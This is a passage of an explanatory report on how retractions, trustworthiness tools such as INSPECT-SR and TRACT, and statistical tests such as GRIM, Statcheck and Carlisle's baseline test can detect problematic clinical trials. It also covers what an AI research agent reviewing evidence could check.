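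The delay matters most for new treatments, where all the trials are recent and critics have had little time to examine them. On older questions, an agent has an advantage over a published review because it can check the trials on the day the user asks. This would help with the 523 reviews in VITALITY that appeared before any of their trials had been retracted. The other 324 (38.3%) appeared after at least one retraction, so a check just before publication could have caught it.

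In 2019, Avenell and colleagues reported integrity concerns about 172 trials to journals. The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers* describes a recent follow-up by the same investigators. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, attached expressions of concern to 38 and published some other notice about 41. The other 70 had no notice, so a search for notices would miss them. The next table shows what an agent would find if every notice appeared in a database it could search.

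| What the agent checks for | Papers it would find, of 172 |
|---|---|
| Retractions only | 23 (13%) |
| Retractions and expressions of concern | 61 (35%) |
| Any editorial notice | 102 (59%) |

Including expressions of concern nearly triples the number. In practice the agent would probably find fewer, because many of the 172 have no indexed notice, according to Avenell, Grey and Bolland in *Correcting academic publications*. They also count 888 systematic reviews that cite these trials. Concerns about a trial don't prove that it is unreliable, and journals have not settled most of these cases. But an agent that treats every trial without a notice as reliable would accept 70 trials about which experts have raised detailed objections. Wilkinson uses the same trials in *Systematic Reviews and Corrections and Retractions* to argue that reviewers cannot rely on retraction status alone.

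Other investigators have had similar experiences. Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025), in *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, followed 891 papers that critics had flagged to journals. Most of the journals had not reached a decision on any of the papers flagged to them, and at three that had decided some cases, the median time to a decision was between 22 and 34 months. *Ten Years later* (2023) looked at 300 publications from a group with known misconduct and found 91 that neither publishers nor institutions had assessed, although the investigators had begun raising concerns a decade earlier.

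Journals sometimes consider concerns about a paper and take no action. *Responses to concerns raised about publications don’t address the concerns raised* (Bolland, Avenell and Grey, 2023) reported statistical anomalies in a group of pain trials. The journals planned no action on most of the trials, so readers can't learn about the dispute from those papers.

Avenell, Grey and Bolland blame the delays partly on fear of legal threats, unanswered letters to authors and institutions, and staff shortages. One publisher had 30 people working on research integrity for 3,000 journals. Editors may not have the final decision. One told them that he and his colleagues had asked their publisher to retract a set of papers, yet 11 of the papers had no notice after five years. In their letter in The BMJ, Avenell and colleagues contrast such delays with a House of Commons committee's recommendation that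 corrections and retractions should take no longer than two months.

The BMJ published a trial of stem cells for heart attack patients on 29 October 2025, attached an expression of concern just two weeks later, and then retracted the trial (BMJ Group, *The BMJ retracts stem cell trial*). An agent that checked only for retractions would have missed the expression of concern and accepted the trial until it was retracted.

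### Do authors correct their reviews afterwards?

An agent often relies on a published review instead of reading every trial. Checking the review's DOI is not enough, because a review can include a retracted trial and have no notice of its own. Xu and colleagues found that most of the reviews in VITALITY that included retracted trials had never been corrected. Updates to some Cochrane reviews removed retracted trials, but journals later retracted other trials in the same reviews.

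Telling authors that their review or guideline relies on retracted trials has little effect. *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, a randomised trial by Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, identified 88 reviews and guidelines that had used 27 retracted trials as evidence. The researchers judged that removing the retracted trials would probably change the findings of 45 of these publications, and substantially change 39. Authors had already corrected two of the 88, so the researchers sent emails about the other 86, up to three times each. They randomised how many authors received the emails and whether the journal's editor did too.

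Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, while including the editor made little difference. Neither approach led to more corrections, and only nine of the publications had been corrected a year later. Because the researchers emailed someone about every publication, the trial cannot show whether the emails led to those nine corrections. Publications whose findings were probably most affected were no more likely to be corrected than the others.

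Cochrane introduced a more systematic procedure in 2026. Cochrane uses the Retraction Watch data to tag retracted studies in CENTRAL, its database of trials, and matches them to the studies in its published reviews. It then contacts each affected review's authors and adds a note to the review that an assessment is under way. The authors use a framework to judge how much the retracted study affects the findings. If the editors lose confidence in the conclusions, they may retract the review. Otherwise, they update the note to tell readers that the conclusions remain reliable.

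The framework does not depend on the reason for a retraction, because publishers may omit it from their notices on legal grounds. It also sets no threshold for retracting a review, because the people Cochrane consulted could not agree on one and there are no established cutoffs for changes in effect size, precision or certainty rating. Cochrane is now researching whether evidence could support such thresholds.

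Cochrane waits for a full update before moving the retracted study to the list of excluded ones, because removing it may require a different statistical model and new certainty ratings. Republishing without a full update would also give the review a new date, wrongly suggesting that the authors had repeated the search for trials. Until the update, the old pooled result stays in the review beneath the editorial note, which an agent could miss if it reads only the abstract or a stored copy.

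The procedure applies only to Cochrane's own reviews. For any review, an agent can look up the included trials itself and rerun the analysis without the retracted ones, if the review's authors have published their data. Bakker and colleagues recommend that review authors always publish their data for this reason.

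## What does trustworthiness screening check, and what does it exclude?

Reviewers can check a suspect trial for signs that it never took place or that its data are wrong, without waiting for a journal to investigate. They can exclude the trial if the doubts are serious enough. More than 150 experts helped develop INSPECT-SR, a tool for these checks, according to Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence*. Cochrane now encourages authors updating their reviews to use it or a similar tool. INSPECT-SR does not cover risk of bias, conflicts of interest or whether the results apply to other patients.

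### How the developers chose 21 checks

The developers began by collecting every check they could find, 116 in total. *A survey of experts to identify methods to detect problematic studies* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2024) reports that 102 came from published work, interviews and the developers' own investigations, and that 71 experts suggested the other 14. Forty of the checks required individual participant data, which reviewers rarely have, so the developers set them aside for a separate tool.

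Volunteers tried most of the other checks on trials in Cochrane reviews. The developers then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts score each item, see how everyone else scored it, and score it again. A check stayed on the list if at least 80% of participants rated its usefulness at 7 or more out of 9. Twenty-nine checks met this threshold, and votes at a series of expert meetings reduced them to 21.

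Forty people tested a draft, typically on three trials each. Wilkinson and colleagues report a median of 45 minutes per trial, with the middle half of testers taking 27 to 74 minutes. Of the 40 testers, 37 thought their judgements were reasonable, but this doesn't show that the judgements were correct.

### What the checks look for

The checks fall into four domains, which the invented tablet trial can illustrate:

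- Notices after publication (three checks). One of the trial's authors may have had two other trials retracted for invented data.
- Conduct, governance and transparency (five checks). The team may have registered the trial after the last resident finished it, or claim to have recruited 200 residents in a week from a home with 60 beds.
- Text and figures (two checks). The table of residents' ages and illnesses may match one in a paper about a different drug, or the methods section may mention pregnant women.
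- Results (eleven checks). The report may describe all the residents as over 75 and then give the youngest person's age as 61. Some of these checks are calculations, such as whether whole numbers could produce the reported average.

In the fabricated version of the tablet trial, the claim that all 200 residents completed the winter improved the trial's rating under RoB 2. But under INSPECT-SR, the reviewer would count the same claim against the trial if it seemed implausible that no resident had died or withdrawn.

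A fabricator who knows this can invent a dozen dropouts, but must then make the totals agree in every table and percentage. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that forgers could use the tool to write more convincing fakes. They expect it to catch and deter many more fakes than it helps create, but they call for research on this, including on forgers who use language models.

Screening would also miss some honest errors. If a spreadsheet mistake swapped the labels on the two groups, for example, every number in the report could still be consistent and plausible.

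### From answers to a decision

The reviewer answers each check with "yes", "no", "unclear" or "not applicable", and "yes" indicates a possible problem. The reviewer then rates each domain as "no concerns", "some concerns" or "serious concerns". Wilkinson and colleagues deliberately did not specify how many "yes" answers lead to each rating. A simple count would treat a retraction and a late registration alike, although a retraction is usually enough for "serious concerns" by itself and a late registration may have an innocent explanation.

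The overall rating should normally be at least as severe as the worst domain rating. Reviewers may also decide that "some concerns" in several domains add up to "serious concerns" overall. They can stop as soon as they reach "serious concerns" overall, so the checks for notices come first because they are quick and may be decisive.

A verdict of "serious concerns" removes a trial from the review, so reviewers need to reach it carefully. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two people screen each trial independently, preferably including someone who knows the medical subject, and that they ask the trial's authors about anything unclear. At 45 minutes per trial, two people would need a combined 15 hours to screen ten trials, before any discussion or correspondence.

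INSPECT-SR has no formula for the final judgement, so an AI research agent would have to make that judgement too. With RoB 2, by contrast, ordinary code can turn the agent's answers into a rating.

### Two other tools

*Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* (Mol, Lai and colleagues, 2023) presents an older tool for deciding which trials need closer investigation. The Cochrane Pregnancy and Childbirth group wrote another tool to decide which trials may enter its reviews. *Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion for systematic reviews* (Weeks, Cuthbert and Alfirevic, 2023) describes how that tool works and the results of applying it.

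| | INSPECT-SR | TRACT | Pregnancy and Childbirth tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 21 checks in four domains | 19 items in seven domains | Four domains with suggested questions |
| When a trial fails | When reviewers judge the concerns serious | No formal cut-off, but major concerns on most items should prompt an investigation | When it does not meet every criterion |
| What happens then | Reviewers exclude it | Someone examines it further, ideally with the original data | It leaves the analysis as "awaiting classification" |

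Several of TRACT's warning signs concern the people who ran the trial, such as having three or fewer authors or a first author who publishes many trials in a short time, for example more than three a year. TRACT also checks how well the report describes allocation concealment, which overlaps with RoB 2, so an honest but badly written report could be marked down twice.

The tools also differ on recruitment. Under TRACT, a difference of more than 15% between the planned and actual number of participants is a major concern. INSPECT-SR's developers advise against penalising trials that recruit too few people, since honest researchers often struggle to find participants.

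The Pregnancy and Childbirth tool depends much more on the authors' cooperation. Its checks include whether they answered emails, supplied their protocol or ethics approval letter, and either shared individual participant data when asked or gave a plausible reason for not doing so. The "awaiting classification" category is useful because it keeps a doubtful trial out of the results without declaring it false.

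### What happened when researchers screened Cochrane reviews

In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*, Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) had volunteers apply 72 candidate checks to 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews. The volunteers raised concerns about 30 of the trials, and serious concerns about six of those. They knew how to evaluate trials but did not need experience of investigating fraud, because the developers wanted to see how ordinary reviewers would manage. The exercise took place before INSPECT-SR was finished, although Lyu and colleagues describe it as a test of the tool.

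Removing all 30 of these trials would have left 11 of the 50 meta-analyses with no trials. That number is high partly because the researchers, to keep the work manageable, had chosen analyses of no more than five trials, and 27 of the 50 contained only one. INSPECT-SR would exclude only the six trials with serious concerns, so it could have left at most six analyses with no trials.

In analyses that still had at least one trial after screening, the estimates changed little on average, and none gained or lost statistical significance. But this understates the effect of screening, because it leaves out the analyses that lost all their trials.

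The researchers also compared the assessors' concerns with risk-of-bias ratings in the reviews that used RoB 1. They found a link only for allocation concealment, where assessors unexpectedly had concerns more often about trials with a low or unclear risk of bias than about those with a high risk. This could be chance, since they made several comparisons, but it would make sense if fabricators tend to describe good methods.

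The comparison with GRADE was inconclusive. The odds ratio was 0.68, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.17, so there could be a substantial relationship or none.

Many of the candidate checks were unworkable. Assessors could not complete five of them for at least 84% of the trials. One of the five required patients' case records, and another required an analysis of the final digits in all of an author's papers. Other checks did little to separate real trials from fake ones because most trials failed or possibly failed them. These included the checks on making data public (81%) and on stating what each author had contributed (69%). The full list took more than three hours to complete for 40 of the trials.

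None of these checks made it into INSPECT-SR. Advance registration did, although 56% of the trials failed or possibly failed that check too.

In a larger exercise, Weeks and colleagues used a finished tool to screen 374 trials from 18 Cochrane reviews of nutrition during and after pregnancy. On the first attempt, 246 met all the criteria. Of the other 128, three already had a retraction or an expression of concern. The researchers set out to ask the remaining 125 trials' authors for more information, allowing them three months to reply. Authors responded for 43 trials, and their answers cleared 35 of these.

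The researchers removed 93 trials (25%) from the analysis, which affected 14 of the 18 reviews. They judged the changes clinically important in six reviews, where removing trials altered the size or direction of an effect, a GRADE rating or the conclusions. One researcher did most of the screening, and the team decided which changes were important, so another team might have counted more or fewer than six.

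A trial can fail the screening without being fake. The usual problems were governance, such as a lack of advance registration, and feasibility, such as an unexplained gap of less than six months between the end of a trial and its publication. Most of the trials had problems in more than one domain, but ten failed only because the researchers lacked information, usually because the trial had been published only as an abstract or a poster.

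### There is no answer key

Neither exercise shows how often the screening was right. Researchers measure the accuracy of a test for a disease by comparing its results with a more reliable diagnosis, but there is no independent record of which published trials are genuine to compare the screening results with.

The proportion of trials that fail screening doesn't show how many were flagged wrongly. Suppose a tool flags 250 of 1,000 trials, a 25% failure rate like the one in the pregnancy reviews. If only 50 of the 1,000 are untrustworthy, at least 200 of the flags are false alarms, but if 250 are untrustworthy, every flag could be correct.

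Wilkinson and colleagues warn against using retractions as the standard for testing a screening tool, because journals' decisions to retract are partly arbitrary. When a tool flags an unretracted trial, the mistake may be the editors' rather than the tool's. If the standard were a retraction or an expression of concern, 28 of the 30 doubtful trials in the Cochrane exercise would count as false alarms. An agent tuned to match retractions would learn to miss the trials that screening is meant to find.

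Weeks and colleagues argue that a screening tool is a reminder to look for obvious problems, not a diagnostic test. They say there may never be a definitive standard for judging its accuracy, but that reviewers should not use this as an excuse to do nothing. This argument supports screening better than it supports excluding every trial that fails, since wrongly excluding a sound trial also distorts the evidence.

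Researchers can at least measure whether reviewers agree, since two people who give the same trial different verdicts can't both be right. In the TRACT pilot, users of a draft checklist gave matching answers on individual items 65% of the time. Agreement fell below 50% only on whether an effect was much larger than in other trials, largely because some users did not know the field.

Markovic, Indukuri and colleagues (2026) built software to help people apply part of INSPECT-SR, and *Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments of Randomised Clinical Trial* has the best figures on how often reviewers using the tool agree. In their data, more than one person assessed 22 of the papers, and the reviewers gave the same overall rating to 16 of those. One paper received eight assessments, which included all three possible ratings.

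### False alarms and fairness

Some false alarms come from the checks themselves. In the 50-review exercise, about a fifth of trials failed or possibly failed a check on whether their statistical tests were correct. Published averages are rounded, so a reviewer who recalculates a test from them can get a slightly different answer even when the original was right. Another 28% failed or possibly failed a comparison of how much the two groups' values varied at the start. The recommended test assumes values follow a bell curve and raises too many alarms when they don't. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes may have made some assessors too suspicious.

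Other false alarms happen because the reviewer doesn't know enough about where the trial took place. One expert in the developers' survey proposed the country of the trial as a check, but the final tool doesn't include it. Wilkinson and colleagues replied that there was little solid evidence on how the rate of problematic trials varies between countries, and that the check would discriminate against honest researchers in the countries it marked down.

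Some of the remaining checks could count against researchers in poorer countries. A reviewer at a large European university may find it implausible that three doctors ran a 200-person trial without outside funding, even though such trials are normal at their hospital. TRACT's use of small author groups as a warning sign has the same weakness. Several survey participants warned that some checks need local knowledge, but the survey drew on little of it. Of the 70 participants who gave their location, 64 worked in Europe, North America, or Australia and Oceania, five in Africa, one in South America and none in Asia.

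INSPECT-SR's developers reply that reviewers already exclude suspect trials by their own criteria, often without explaining them. Applying one public list of checks to every eligible trial is fairer than investigating only the trials someone distrusts. The developers also stress that a concern is not an accusation of misconduct. Reviewers have to record their reasons, so the trial's authors can respond to them.

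Weeks and colleagues consider a right of reply essential because rules on research governance differ around the world. Their results support this. Without the authors' replies, 34% of the trials would have failed instead of 25%, and the replies cleared the trial in 35 of 43 cases. Like Mol and colleagues, they would put the burden of proof on authors, who know what happened in the trial. But a missing reply is weak evidence against a trial. Weeks and colleagues could find no working author address for 18 trials and got no answer about another 39, and they excluded all 57 from the analysis.

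An agent that finishes its report in half an hour can't wait three months for an emailed reply that supplies missing information. If it treats the missing information as a failure, it will reject some sound trials that a human team would have cleared after waiting for the reply. INSPECT-SR's "unclear" answer suits these cases better.

### Which checks could an agent carry out?

The next table sorts the 21 checks by the main kind of work each requires. The grouping is approximate because most checks need some judgement at the end.

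| Kind of work | Checks |
|---|---|
| Look up (3) | Retraction of the trial; other notices about it; notices about the team's other studies |
| Compare documents (7) | Timing of registration; article against registry entry; copied or out-of-place text and tables; duplicated or altered figures; participants against eligibility criteria; text, tables and figures against each other; different papers about the same trial |
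| Calculate (4) | Group sizes, given the method of allocation; inconsistent numbers of participants; impossible averages and variances; errors in statistical results |
| Judge (7) | Ethical approval; speed of recruitment; methods, given the resources; participants' characteristics at the start; losses to follow-up; outcomes; any other contradictions |

Agents may do some of the comparisons better than people. The assessors in the 50-review exercise had no practical way to search the literature for copied tables, and Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this routinely without automation. They also expect calculations to be easier to automate than checks that require subject knowledge.

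However, the judgements seem to matter most. In that exercise, failing any of 11 checks was associated with concerns about the trial overall. Six of the 11 were about the plausibility of the participants' characteristics, the number who withdrew, the size of the effect, the staffing, and two aspects of recruitment. This is suggestive at best, because the same people answered the checks and gave the overall verdict.

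The published results on language models and INSPECT-SR cover only the easier checks in the table. INSPECT-AI, the software described by Markovic and colleagues, handles the three look-ups and the check on registration timing. Alison Avenell, the paper's senior author, has investigated many of the trials that journals were slow to retract. She holds a UK government-funded research grant to explore how models could help reviewers apply INSPECT-SR.

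A reviewer uploads a trial report as a PDF. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an inexpensive model from early 2025, finds the registration number and recruitment dates, with a short explanation of each choice. Ordinary software then searches trial registries, the Retraction Watch Database and PubPeer, a site where researchers comment on published papers. The software applies fixed rules to this evidence to suggest answers. For example, it suggests a concern if the trial was registered after recruitment started. The reviewer sees the evidence and accepts or changes each answer.

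The reviewers' final decision matched the software's suggestion for 86.4% of the 514 answers. The last column of this table covers the papers that more than one person assessed.

| Check | Reviewer agreed with the software | Papers on which reviewers agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | 91% | 15 of 18 |
| Other notices about the trial | 96% | 16 of 19 |
| Notices about the team's other studies | 84% | 17 of 18 |
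| Timing or absence of registration | 74% | 8 of 18 |

The reviewers saw the software's suggestions before they answered, so the 86.4% does not measure accuracy. They even disagreed about whether three papers had been retracted, which should be a matter of fact. Publishers' websites block the software, so it can miss a retraction that is not in the PDF or the Retraction Watch Database. Markovic and colleagues suspect that some reviewers accepted its answer without checking the publisher's site as instructed.

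A database match is not enough to establish a problem with an author's other work. The software flagged one author because a computer engineer with the same name had a retraction. In another case, it raised a concern about a correction that merely added a missing acknowledgement. Both reviewers noticed these errors, but an agent working alone would need to confirm the person's identity and read the notice to avoid penalising researchers who share a name with someone else.

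Registration produced the most disagreement, even though comparing two dates is easy. To judge whether the dates are a problem, reviewers need to know what is acceptable practice in clinical trials. A newer model would probably extract the dates more reliably, but that wouldn't determine how much a late registration matters.

INSPECT-AI costs little to run. Markovic and colleagues spent $1.34 on the language model during a two-month pilot in which 13 volunteers assessed 69 papers, and they estimate that each extra paper costs under ten cents. Cost matters because few reviewers use screening tools, which Monash University attributes to the time, expertise and resources required. People still do the other 17 checks, including all the calculations and judgements of plausibility. A planned project at Monash will compare models with human assessors on a wider range of integrity problems, in trial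 reports and individual participant data.

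## Can statistical tests find invented data?

Some of INSPECT-SR's checks on a trial's results are calculations. They work because the numbers in an accurate report must be consistent, and someone who invents a table may not notice that two entries contradict each other.

### Impossible averages

Suppose 20 residents in the tablet trial rate their health in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the report gives an average of 3.47. Their ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 ratings can average 3.47.

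Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, turned this arithmetic into a check called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means). The user multiplies the reported average by the number of people (3.47 × 20 = 69.4), rounds to the nearest whole number (69), divides that by the number of people (3.45) and compares the result with the reported average.

GRIM works best on small groups. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a randomly mistyped average has an 80% chance of failing. With 75 people the chance is 25%, and with 100 it is zero. The tablet trial had 100 people in each group, so GRIM couldn't test a two-decimal average for either group as a whole. It could still test percentages, because no whole number of people is 10.4% of 100. A related test, GRIMMER, checks whether whole-number answers could produce the reported standard deviation.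 Scrutiny's *GRIMMER basics* explains how to run it with free software.

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology articles and could apply GRIM to 71. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible average and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error. This is good evidence that GRIM detects reporting errors, but it doesn't show how well GRIM detects fabrication.

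GRIM can also raise false alarms. It is valid only if the answers are whole numbers and the number of people is known, as *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) explains. If one of the 20 residents skipped the question, 19 answers adding up to 66 would give an average of 3.47. An agent therefore needs the number of people who answered each question, which many reports don't state.

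### P-values that don't match

A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if only chance were at work. Researchers calculate it from a test statistic, so anyone can repeat that calculation. Statcheck, one of the tools that *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* covers, scans papers for p-values and test statistics and recalculates the p-values.

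A reader can also recalculate a p-value from the published averages and standard deviations. A trial of epilepsy drugs in children reported a p-value of 0.07 for the difference in IQ between its three groups before treatment, but the averages and standard deviations in the same report give about 0.000007. Nick Brown, one of GRIM's two inventors, examined this trial in the blog post *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs* (2017). He found that changing one group's average from 92.0 to 96.0 would bring the p-value to nearly 0.07, so a single mistyped digit may explain the discrepancy.

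A correct p-value doesn't mean that the data are real. Brown and Heathers open their paper with a made-up experiment on whether a soft drink makes students believe that pigs can fly. Both groups' average ratings are impossible, but the reported test statistic exactly matches those averages and their standard deviations, and the p-value is correct, so Statcheck would find nothing wrong. They treat this combination as a warning sign because it suggests that someone typed invented averages into an online calculator.

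### Groups that are too alike or too different

John Carlisle's test uses the table that describes each group before treatment. If chance alone decided who got the treatment, any difference between the groups in age or weight is also due to chance. The p-values for these differences should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth below 0.1 and a tenth above 0.9. Someone who invents the table will usually want the groups to look alike, and may produce too many p-values close to 1 without realising it.

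Carlisle calculates a p-value for each characteristic and combines them, usually by Stouffer's method. This converts each p-value into a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve, and then calculates:

combined z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) ÷ √k

where k is the number of characteristics. Brown gives an example with ten p-values: 0.95, 0.84, 0.43, 0.75, 0.92, 0.87, 0.83, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.84. None is remarkable alone, but their z-scores add up to 9.2. Dividing by √10 gives 2.91, and the probability of a combined score that high is 0.0018. In this version, a result near 0 means that the groups are too alike and a result near 1 means that they are too different.

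Carlisle (2017), in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling*, applied the test to 5,087 trials from eight journals. By chance, 10% of the combined p-values should fall within 0.05 of 0 or 1. The figure was 15.2% for the 5,015 unretracted trials and 43% for the 72 retracted ones. Carlisle concluded that some results were too extreme for the published numbers to be correct. For 43 unretracted trials, the probability of such an extreme result by chance was below one in a quadrillion.

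The test is poor at sorting individual trials, though. With a threshold of one in 10,000, it flagged only eight of the 72 retracted trials, along with 82 unretracted ones. Seven of those eight were by the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii and his colleagues. Some of the 64 retracted trials it missed may have had genuine data, since journals also retract trials for lacking proper ethical approval. Carlisle lists several explanations other than fraud for the unusual tables, including honest error and characteristics that are related to each other.

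### Honest reasons for a suspicious table

Related characteristics are a problem because Stouffer's method assumes that the p-values are independent. *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials* points out that randomisation makes the p-value for each characteristic evenly distributed but doesn't make the p-values independent. If the heavier residents all happen to land in one group, that group will probably have higher blood pressure too. In Brown's example, a correlation of 0.5 between the ten z-scores would raise the combined p-value from 0.0018 to about 0.11, which is unremarkable.

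Brown checked three trials from near the top of Carlisle's list for the New England Journal of Medicine. One was the epilepsy trial. Another, on hepatitis B, reported three liver scores, one of which was the sum of the other two. Leaving out the sum raised the combined p-value from 0.00002 to 0.001. The third, a psoriasis trial, seems to have labelled standard deviations as standard errors, which would put the standard deviation of the patients' ages at about 80 years. Correcting this raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.79. Brown had chosen trials with few characteristics, in which one error has a large effect, so they may not be typical.

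In *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, Klang and Olsson (2026) tested how much such problems matter in 568 trials added to PubMed in February 2022. The table gives the share of trials in the most extreme 5% at each end of the distribution.

| | Groups too alike | Groups too different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 5% | 5% | 10% |
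| Observed | 7.9% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| After allowing for mislabelled standard deviations | 6.3% | 14.3% | 20.6% |
| Assuming a correlation of 0.4 | 3.3% | 13.7% | 17.1% |
| Assuming a correlation of 0.8 | 1.1% | 8.1% | 9.2% |

Klang and Olsson think it unlikely that all the characteristics in every trial have a correlation as high as 0.8, and they recommend the method for screening. But groups that are too alike are a more likely sign of invention than groups that are too different, because few fabricators would deliberately make the groups look different. The excess of trials with groups that are too alike was small to begin with, and it disappears at a correlation of 0.4.

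Rounding can also make groups look too similar. Average ages of 81.4 and 81.0 appear identical when reported in whole years. In *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, Barnett (2023) simulated trials with no invented data and found that a related test of p-values raised many false alarms when the numbers were heavily rounded. Klang and Olsson found no significant difference between trials that reported more and fewer decimal places, so rounding may matter less in practice.

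Barnett also wrote software that extracted these tables from 2,245 published trials. He concluded that automatically screening every submitted trial would be difficult because authors lay out their tables so differently, but that his method could help check trials or authors already under suspicion. Newer models can probably read the tables more reliably. But even if an agent read every table perfectly, using the 10% threshold would flag one honest trial in ten by chance.

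### What one journal found in the participant data

Published tables contain only a few dozen numbers, but a spreadsheet of individual participant data may contain thousands. Carlisle, an editor at the journal Anaesthesia, examined 526 trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020, and obtained the spreadsheets for 153 of them. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020), he classed data as false if, for example, they contained copied rows, impossible values or wrong calculations, whether or not anyone had intended to deceive. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought a journal would have retracted it had the flaws been found after publication.

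| | Trials | False data | "Zombie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With participant data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without participant data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All submissions | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

Other researchers often quote the 26% without this context. Wilkinson and colleagues say that 26% of trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* were problematic, but the figure for all submissions was 8%. The 8% is probably too low, because Carlisle did not see the participant data for most submissions. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity* describes the 26% as trials with fabricated data, but Carlisle also counted trials as zombies if he thought incompetence had ruined them.

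The gap between 44% and 2% does not isolate what participant data add. Until early 2019, Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when something about a trial made him suspicious, which happened for 16 of 314 trials. A high rate of false data among those 16 is unsurprising. After that, the journal routinely asked for data from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts and obtained spreadsheets for 137 of 212 trials.

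The early requests can't explain much of the gap, though, because the results were almost the same for the later trials. Carlisle's breakdown by country implies that about 60 of these 137 trials (44%) had false data and 35 (26%) were zombies. But they weren't a random sample either, and Carlisle knew where each one came from. False data were about as common in spreadsheets from the seven countries (48 of 108) as in those from elsewhere (12 of 29), yet he classed 34 of the 108 as zombies and only one of the 29.

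One possible reason is that the journal requested data from other countries mainly for trials it had provisionally accepted, so editors had already rejected the weakest ones. Carlisle also asks whether his own expectations about some countries influenced his judgement.

A better approach is to compare how investigators detected the faults in each trial. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) reviewed the records for 209 of the later submissions. Thirty-five had flaws serious enough for retraction, and the journal had participant data for all of them. In 14 of the 35 (40%), the only recorded problem was in those data, so someone who had read only the manuscript would probably have missed it. The true share that such a reader would miss may be higher, because investigators also used the participant data to find some of the errors in the reported results.

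Bramley and colleagues also rated these 35 trials with RoB 2. Only two had a low risk of bias, while 21 raised some concerns and 12 had a high risk. High-risk ratings were more common among 27 trials with milder problems (44% against 34%), so RoB 2 didn't pick out the worst of the doubtful trials. These ratings can't show whether it separates sound trials from unsound ones, because the sound trials weren't rated.

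### What this means for an agent that reads only papers

An agent that runs GRIM, Statcheck and Carlisle's test on published papers will find some bad trials. Carlisle identified three "zombies", his term for trials with too much false data to be trusted, without a spreadsheet of individual patient data. One reported 32 patient counts, all of them even. If odd and even counts were equally likely, the odds against this would be about four billion to one. In another, 21 of 23 p-values were wrong, and the third had copied data and graphs from an earlier paper. An agent could detect all of these problems.

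But a trial that passes such tests may still contain false data. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had a combined p-value above 0.01 on Carlisle's own test of the baseline table, so an agent that asked for participant data only when the table looked suspicious would have missed most of them. An agent should report that it found no inconsistencies in the published numbers, and should not call the data genuine.

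Carlisle suggests that reviewers could also rerun a meta-analysis many times, each time removing a random third of the trials. An agent could do this without knowing which trials are false, and a conclusion that often changed would deserve less confidence. The one-third figure is rough because it comes from submissions to one journal.

Getting participant data is harder for an agent than for an editor. In *Ask, and it shall be given you*, Bramley reports that when Anaesthesia requested data for 68 submitted trials, authors supplied them for 59 (87%). They presumably did so because they wanted the journal to publish their work. The request also led authors to find their own errors in six trials. Only two of the 68 manuscripts stated that the data were in a public database, where an agent could have found them without asking anyone.

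### Checks on participant data

People who invent a spreadsheet have to fill in thousands of cells, and many save time by copying. Carlisle coloured the cells by value to make repeats visible, looked for sequences that recurred further down a column, and counted how often each final digit appeared. In one trial that Anaesthesia had already published, the copied blocks became obvious only when he sorted the 536 rows by age, height and weight. He had to compare the spreadsheets from three other submissions by the same authors to notice that the submissions shared some participants, with details such as age or height changed.

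Checking one spreadsheet could take Carlisle more than 24 hours, and he sometimes found false data only on a second or third look. Much of this work is repetitive, so software could help.

*Development of the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool* (Hunter, Aberoumand and colleagues, 2023) presents a standard set of 31 checks, some of which run automatically. Thirteen use published information and 18 require participant data. Those 18 cover such things as repeated patterns, impossible dates, the order in which people joined each group, and whether related measurements rise and fall together. In a trial with babies, for example, heavier newborns should generally be longer.

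Hunter and colleagues had a reviewer test the tool on 13 datasets without knowing which were suspect. The reviewer rejected all five that journal editors had identified as problematic and accepted the other eight. This is encouraging, but with only five bad datasets in the test, a tool that catches only about half of them could plausibly have produced the same result. Editors had already noticed problems in those five, so they may have been easier to detect than average.

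They also tried the tool on 116 trials in newborn babies and got quite different results from Carlisle's. It flagged at least one possible problem in 57 of the 73 trials with participant data, but the trial investigators resolved most of these, and the team excluded only three trials (4%). Of the 43 trials without participant data, the team excluded nine (21%). Researchers who agree to share their data with a meta-analysis may have less to hide, and they can also explain oddities that would otherwise count against them.

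### When the fabricator uses AI

All of these tests depend on the fabricator making mistakes. If someone generates plausible records for each participant and correctly calculates the results from them, the averages will pass GRIM and the p-values will pass Statcheck. Language models make this easier for people without statistical training.

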